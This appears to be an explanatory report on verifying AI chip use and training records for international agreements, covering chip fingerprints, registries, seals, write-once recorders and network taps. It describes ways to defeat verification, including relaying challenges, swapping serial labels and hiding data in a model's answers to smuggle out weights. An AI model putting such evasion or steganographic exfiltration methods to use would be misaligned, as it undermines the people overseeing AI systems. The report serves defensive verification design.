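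In a test on 24 Nvidia H200 chips, one run of the program identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match from two runs raised this to 100%. A data centre with 100,000 chips would create far more chances to confuse one chip with another. Even if the error rate stayed at 1.2%, running the program once on each chip would misidentify 1,200 of them. Tee and Happel also don't know whether the fingerprints remain stable as chips age, are moved or change temperature.

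Security is the harder problem, because an owner might build a model of the chip that predicts its answers, or pass the verifier's request to the real chip at another site. The delay should expose such a relay, but each run lasts about 2.9 seconds. An owner who made the program 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds to hide the delay, enough time for light to travel 4,350 kilometres and back. Tee and Happel list this kind of optimisation among the attacks that still need to be ruled out.

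### Serial numbers and stickers

A registry lists every chip by serial number, with its owner and location. Governments could set one up fairly soon, and Ansari rates it as a near-term measure that needs no fundamental research. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found a registry of chip locations in seven.

A serial number proves little if it is printed on a label, as a current criminal case illustrates. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, and two others with conspiring to divert $2.5 billion worth of servers containing Nvidia chips to China. One defendant and an accomplice allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers to dummy servers (Fortune, 2026). According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates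 diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the indictment places this shortly before a US Commerce Department check in December 2025. The dummies were allegedly meant to convince inspectors that the real servers had never left Southeast Asia. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Liaw had pleaded not guilty.

If the allegations are true, the trick required no knowledge of chips. Asking the dummies for a signature would have exposed it, because they did not work. An inspector therefore has to compare the registry with something the chip computes, such as a signature or fingerprint. The registry also has to contain the right public key or fingerprint from the start.

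Existing chips are a problem for any new registry. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China. The rest belonged to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

### Seals and enclosures

A seal shows that somebody has opened a box if the intruder cannot repair or replace the seal. Nuclear inspectors have long used seals together with cameras. Petrie and Aarne think both would be fairly simple to adapt to data centres, which usually have cameras already. They note that people can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but they hope nobody could defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's chips without being noticed.

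A sensing enclosure detects physical intrusion. One design surrounds the chip with a fine conducting mesh and measures its electrical properties, which change if someone cuts or drills through it. Another sends radio waves around the inside and monitors how they reflect. When the sensors detect an intrusion, the enclosure can erase the chip's keys, or it can burn antifuses spread throughout the chip to disable it permanently. The burned antifuses also leave a permanent sign that something triggered the sensors. Manufacturers would have to design these antifuses into the chip, so existing chips cannot use this response.

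The mesh itself can act as a PUF, with the chip computing its key from the mesh's irregularities. Cutting the mesh then destroys the key even if the power is off. O'Gara and colleagues see this as an advantage over active sensors, which need a battery whenever the chip is unplugged, including during shipping. Petrie and Aarne caution that computing the key can take seconds, which is too long to stop some attacks. They would combine the mesh with sensors that react within milliseconds.

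An enclosure for AI chips has to let air or liquid through to remove heat, up to 1,200 watts from one Nvidia B200. Technicians also need to replace faulty parts, and a false alarm could destroy an expensive chip in the middle of a training run. A separate recorder avoids much of this, because a small processor needs little cooling and could sit in the kind of sealed module that banks use for their cryptographic keys. The cables carrying readings from the AI chips to the recorder would still be exposed.

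Petrie and Aarne counted four products with the highest US government rating for such modules, all from IBM or a company called Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, though researchers had broken an older IBM model. Neither company publishes much about its defences. Petrie and Aarne conclude that states can likely defeat the best current enclosures, but that the cost per device is hard to estimate.

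### Inspection and the problem of a single recorder

Ansari argues that hardware does not have to be tamper-proof to be useful against a state. A state's laboratories can open a chip, probe it and edit its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips one at a time is economically implausible. The aim should be for any tampering to leave evidence that inspectors can find, as in nuclear verification. Ansari worries more about a state that plants a weakness at the design or manufacturing stage, which would affect every chip in a production run and mean that seals protected chips that were already compromised.

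The argument from scale is persuasive for meters on 100,000 AI chips but much less so for a write-once record, because the hashes of a whole training run can fit on one small chip. A state that wants to falsify the record has to defeat only one recorder, and can afford to spend millions of dollars on it.

Spreading the record over more chips helps only if a forger has to replace many of them. Suppose a developer keeps its hashes on 1,000 recorder chips, and inspectors examine 100 at random. If the developer has replaced 50, the inspectors have a better than 99% chance of picking at least one replacement. If it has replaced only one, their chance is 10%. If the developer has to chain the hashes, changing an early entry means replacing every later chip as well, but changing the last entry still means replacing only one.

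These figures assume that an inspector can recognise a replacement, which depends on the keys, fingerprints and seals. The evidence on inspection as a whole is more encouraging. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists on-site inspection as an established method and rates it highly, but calls it invasive. Ansari considers it deployable now. He cites a four-level scale for AI audits whose top level combines short-notice visits with destructive tests on hardware samples. The scale's designers say that level is not yet feasible.

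Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime in which inspectors at first have ongoing physical access to the chips, alongside tamper-proof cameras and outside measurements of power and network traffic. They expect this to be technically sufficient to prevent violations at monitored sites. If doubts remain, the inspectors can have the whole site switched off. This prevents forbidden training, but it does not recover a record that someone has already replaced. Koopmanschap and Barten do not address whether states would accept such intrusion.

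Chain of custody has to begin before the recorder reaches the data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten would track every AI chip from the factory through testing and packaging to its installation. They think this is practical because few companies can make the chips. TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory that goes with them. A recorder based on a common processor like the RP2350 has no such bottleneck, since anyone can buy an identical processor. The verifier would itself have to choose the chip, register its key or fingerprint, seal the chip and watch over it until the audit.

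Protecting one small object this way for several months takes a lot of effort. Bethencourt and colleagues made a similar comparison for elections and concluded that a short fingerprint should be easier to deliver safely than a chip.

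## Write-once media compared with giving hashes to the verifier

Instead of sealing and guarding a recorder chip, a developer could send each hash to the auditor, who would keep it in an ordinary file. The developer can't edit that file, so it can't change the log unnoticed, whatever medium the log is on. The auditor doesn't need to inspect a chip, so swapping one would achieve nothing. The auditor also knows when each hash arrived, which it couldn't learn from fuses alone. At one hash an hour, the hashes from a 100-day run take up only 77 kilobytes, but an RP2350 would run out of room after about fifteen days.

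This is the main objection to using write-once storage as evidence, and it is largely right when the auditor has a reliable connection to the developer and keeps its own files safe. But neither sending a hash nor burning one to write-once media makes the entry true. The most developed version of the alternative therefore does not leave the hashing to the developer.

### Hashing everything that enters or leaves

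A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. The Frankfurt stock exchange has used 60 of them to capture and time-stamp its network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every cable between an AI cluster and the outside world. These taps would hash the traffic and send the verifier only the hashes. The verifier could later choose any hash and demand the data behind it. A developer could still run a forbidden job inside the cluster, but would struggle to get the results out without leaving a hash it couldn't explain.

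*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (June 2026) extends the idea to a complete inspection system for rival states. Cankaya wrote this working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The system would handle a user's question to a chatbot as follows.

1. The question enters the cluster over a tapped cable, and the answer leaves over the same cable, often one token at a time.
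2. The tap hashes the passing data in groups of packets, the small units in which networks carry data. It does not work out where one answer ends and the next begins.
3. The hashes leave on an optical fibre that divides in two, with one branch for each party. Both parties store the hashes and note when they arrived. The tap adds no time of its own, because the last digits of a time-stamp could carry a hidden message.
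4. The developer recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. It keeps the traffic and writes a manifest, a list of what each stretch of traffic contained.
5. Weeks later, the verifier picks this hash at random and sends it back over a one-way link as a challenge.
6. The developer feeds the matching traffic, and the details needed to repeat the calculation, into an isolated group of computers in its own building. The developer, the verifier and a third party each trust a different one of these computers.
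7. Each computer checks the traffic against the hash, runs the model again to see whether it gives the same answer, and checks that the answer complied with the rules.
8. If the computers agree, both parties receive the result. When nothing is wrong, it can consist of the challenged hash alone.

The manifest matters because one hash can cover packets from more than one answer. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, each packet holds one token, and the model gives one answer of 120 tokens and then another of 70. The first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second, so the developer has to find both answers to meet the challenge.

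### Avoiding chips that both sides must trust

A tap might leak the developer's secrets if the verifier built it, or skip some of the traffic if the developer did. A chip that both sides had inspected and trusted would solve this, but Cankaya thinks that is close to impossible for rival states. Researchers have hidden a malicious function in a chip by changing only its dopants, the traces of other elements that control how silicon conducts. The altered chip had no extra parts and the same layout, so even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the change. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and, by Cankaya's account, succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

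In the tap design, therefore, the only parts that both sides must trust do no computing. The simplest optical splitter is two fibres with their glass cores fused together, and an inspector can check the join under a microscope. For everything else, each side relies on its own processors and uses the splitters to watch what the other side's processors send.

Some fields in a network packet have to contain random numbers, and whoever chooses those numbers could use them to hide a message. Cankaya and colleagues have each side commit to a number before either reveals one, and the device combines the two so that neither side can control the result.

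FlexHEG attaches a guarantee processor to each AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives an overview of the design, in which the enclosure wipes the processor's signing key if anyone tampers with it. The system's guarantees therefore depend on the processor and enclosure keeping that key secret, so Petrie and Aarne want outsiders to be able to audit the processor even if they trust neither its designers nor its manufacturers. Cankaya advises the field to give up, at least for now, on general-purpose processors of this kind for rival states.

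In return for this risk, FlexHEG's processor beside each chip can monitor work that never leaves the cluster and stop the chip from breaking a rule. Taps at the edge of the cluster do neither. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe a mix of the two approaches, with simple single-purpose devices in each data centre and one shared data centre, which both sides have verified, for confidential analysis. They think serious effort could make such a scheme possible within a few years.

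Taps also have the advantage of working with chips that developers already own. Baker and colleagues point out that replacing four million H100s because of a flaw in their security features would cost $120 billion, at $30,000 each.

### Storage and cost

Cankaya and colleagues calculate an upper limit on storage for a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips that generates 200 million tokens a second. They assume that every token travels in its own packet and that the tap hashes every packet separately. In a year, the verifier would receive 6.3 × 10<sup>15</sup> hashes, totalling 200 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), and the developer would have to keep about 1,260 petabytes of traffic. At €500 for a 28-terabyte hard disk, the developer's disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre.

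The real figures should be much lower, because most of that traffic is the overhead of about 200 bytes around each token. Hashing 150 packets at a time would also cut the verifier's share from 200 petabytes to about 1.3 petabytes.

Hashing tokens in larger groups also protects the developer's secrets. If a hash covers a single token and the rest of the hashed data is predictable, the verifier can hash each of the roughly 200,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary and see which one matches. The commitment to a number from 0 to 10 has the same weakness. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialised chip could guess almost any sensible sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month, and they recommend at least ten tokens per hash.

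The other costs also look modest. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* puts the initial cost of taps between a data centre and the outside world at less than 0.01% of the data centre's cost. The developer must also be unable to send data out by radio or through the power cables. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* estimates that the materials for the enclosures, sensors and jamming equipment to prevent this would cost less than 1% of the cluster's cost.

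Write-once media could hardly hold this much traffic. The 1,260 petabytes would fill 70,000 WORM tapes of 18 terabytes each, or almost ten million of the largest Blu-ray discs. A write-once medium could still hold a daily Merkle root of the tap's hashes.

### What the taps miss

Cankaya and colleagues designed their taps for clusters that answer users' questions, but a training run is harder to cover. When a model answers questions, a few hundred chips can work as a self-contained group, with taps only on the cables that lead out of it. Training requires far more traffic between chips, so the verifier would have to either treat the entire cluster as one group or tap its internal links. Baker and colleagues estimate that traffic through one internal tap could fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds or less, so the tap could probably keep only random samples.

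With taps only around the whole cluster, the verifier would have hashes of the training data going in and the finished weights coming out, but not of the steps in between. An evaluation score would cross a tap when someone outside the cluster read it. The auditor would need an honest manifest to find that score among billions of other packets.

A developer could also hide information in a model's ordinary answers. Replays don't always reproduce an answer exactly, so the verifier has to tolerate some differences, which leaves room for about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 200,000 chips could smuggle out 40 megabits a second this way, enough for a one-terabyte model in under three days. They assume that every chip is fully busy and that the developer controls all the answers. More exact replays would remove most of the room for hidden data.

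Nobody has yet built the whole device. A simulation in Python handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. But other researchers have built equipment that cleans network traffic at 100 gigabits a second, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months.

Like recorder chips, the taps need guards and cameras, because a developer could replace a tap or run a cable around it. But a developer who replaces a tap can falsify only the hashes it sends from then on, while one who replaces a recorder chip can falsify the entire history.

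### What a record on site adds

A record kept at the developer's premises is most useful when the site has no connection to the verifier. A military data centre may have none, and a state may refuse to let monitoring equipment send anything out. Baker and colleagues suggest disconnecting such equipment from the internet, partly to stop it leaking secrets and partly to stop the verifier sending a sabotage command to many devices at once. Inspectors would read the logs on site under the owner's supervision, as those from the International Atomic Energy Agency do.

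Months may pass between the verifier's visits. During that time the verifier has no hash, so the local record is the only one. Write-once storage adds the most protection in this period, but the owner also has the most time to replace or attack the recorder in private, so the recorder's seals and keys matter as much as the fuses inside it.

Baker and colleagues describe using fuses to keep a permanent count of certificates, which takes very little storage. An AI chip signs a certificate for each job it runs and advances the count, so an inspector can tell if the developer withholds one. The inspector sends a random number when requesting the count, and the chip includes it in the signed reply, so the developer can't reuse an old reply. There must be enough fuses that the count never runs out, and the count is only as reliable as the chip's built-in software, which has to advance it for every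 certificate.

A local record could also help settle a dispute about whether a hash arrived. Suppose the link fails on Friday evening and comes back on Monday morning. The developer blames a broken cable, but the verifier suspects that somebody cut it to hide something. Cankaya raises the open question of whether taps should sign a running Merkle root to stop a developer from dropping hashes on the way. Each new root would cover all the earlier hashes, so Monday's first root would expose any attempt to replace those from the weekend. If a sealed recorder also burned a root every hour, an inspector could check whether the tap had worked all weekend. The 60 hourly roots would use 60 of the RP2350's 370 places. Flash memory in the same sealed box would work almost as well, unless somebody broke into the recorder's software.

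The verifier could lose its hashes in a fire or a break-in, although ordinary backups would protect against this. It could also change a hash and then accuse the developer of failing to produce the right data. A signature from the tap would not convince an outsider, because the verifier may have built the tap and could have kept a copy of its key.

A simple remedy is for both parties to sign each day's Merkle root and keep each other's signatures. If the verifier later presents a different root, that root won't have the developer's signature. This needs no special storage and leaves only the hashes since the last exchange open to dispute. A write-once recorder under both parties' seals could protect those. Where the developer has a connection to the verifier, write-once storage is therefore most useful as a short-term backup and a way to settle disputes, with the verifier's copy as the main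 record.

### Public logs, protected flash and security chips

A developer that doesn't want to rely on one verifier could put its hashes in a public transparency log, a growing Merkle tree that anybody can check. Web browsers have relied on such logs for years to expose wrongly issued website certificates.

Independent organisations called witnesses check the log's operator. Each witness stores the last root it signed, and signs a new one only after checking a proof that the new log extends the old one. Suppose an auditor accepts a root only if five of seven witnesses have signed it. The operator would need ten signatures to get two conflicting histories accepted, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both. A developer that kept two histories would therefore have to choose which one to log at the time, rather than after an auditor asked. The main disadvantage is that outsiders can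 see how often the developer adds entries, which may reveal when it runs tests.

Replay-protected flash is a small, separate area of an ordinary flash chip, common in phones. One widely used type offers up to 16 megabytes, enough for about half a million hashes. It accepts new data only with a valid tag computed from a secret key, and a permanent counter goes up with every write. Whoever holds the key can still overwrite an old hash. If an auditor expects 100 writes and the counter reads 101, the auditor can tell that something has changed, but not what.

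Many computers also contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that can keep a counter and sign its value. A recorder could use such a counter to number its log entries. A cheat can't reuse old numbers by deleting the counter and creating a new one, because the new one starts above the highest value that any earlier counter reached.

Both devices work well against an intruder who has only software access, but they rely on keys inside hardware that the developer owns. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student with a laptop who broke Intel's TPM in 2020, despite its high security certification.

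The table compares these options using the five questions about any record.

| Question | Write-once recorder on site | Hashes the developer sends | Hashes from the verifier's taps | Public log with witnesses | Protected flash or TPM counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the entry true? | Depends on what feeds the recorder | Depends on the developer | Yes for the traffic; a replay tests what produced it | Depends on the developer | Depends on what feeds the device |
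| Is the record complete? | Numbered entries expose gaps | Numbered entries expose gaps | Covers all traffic on tapped cables, but not work that stays inside | Numbered entries expose gaps | The counter exposes gaps |
| Has anyone changed it? | Written bits are very hard to reverse; blank bits need a code | Any change shows | Any change shows | Any change shows, unless enough witnesses collude | Changes show while the keys stay secret |
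| Is this the original medium? | Needs keys, seals and guards | Doesn't matter | Matters for the tap, not for hashes already sent | Doesn't matter | Needs keys, seals and guards |
| Can the verifier still read it? | Until the owner destroys it | While the verifier keeps its copy | While the verifier keeps its copy | While anybody keeps a copy | Until the owner destroys it |

In the last row, "it" means the hash. With every option, the developer's disks may hold the only copy of the log or traffic that was hashed.

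### When the data behind a hash is missing

A hash is useless as evidence if the developer has deleted the log it was computed from. If deletion had no consequences, a developer would always do better to delete an embarrassing record than to change it.

Cankaya therefore counts a missing record as an outright failure, just like a record that doesn't match its hash. Other problems lead to an investigation first. For example, if a replay gives a different answer, the developer may have lied about its settings or the equipment may be faulty.

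Cankaya also warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as a deliberate violation, but that excusing every fault would let a developer explain away real violations. The traffic in the upper estimate would fill 45,000 disks. If 1% of them failed annually, a developer with no second copy would lose the contents of 450 disks each year without intending to cheat. The strict rule for missing data is still reasonable, because a developer can prevent most losses by keeping a second copy.

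A verifier can catch large-scale deletion with relatively few random challenges. If 1% of the hashes have no data behind them, 300 challenges have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1% are missing data, the same chance takes about 3,000 challenges. These numbers barely depend on the total number of hashes.

Random challenges would probably miss a single deleted evaluation, just as random inspections would probably miss a single replaced recorder chip. An auditor should therefore ask for the data behind every important evaluation and use random challenges for everything else. Checking all of these evaluations is practical because their files are small compared with the traffic.

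The rules also have to state how long the developer must keep the data. Users' conversations may contain medical details or state secrets, and Baker and colleagues note that some AI companies let customers choose to have nothing stored. They suggest keeping such data for only a short time, perhaps days, or letting customers hold their own records and produce them on request. The verifier could also choose a random sample using only the hashes, and the developer could then delete all the data outside that sample without failing a later challenge. But the verifier could not go back and inspect the deleted traffic with better software. Cankaya counts on the possibility of such later inspections to deter cheats, who would have to guess what future software might find.
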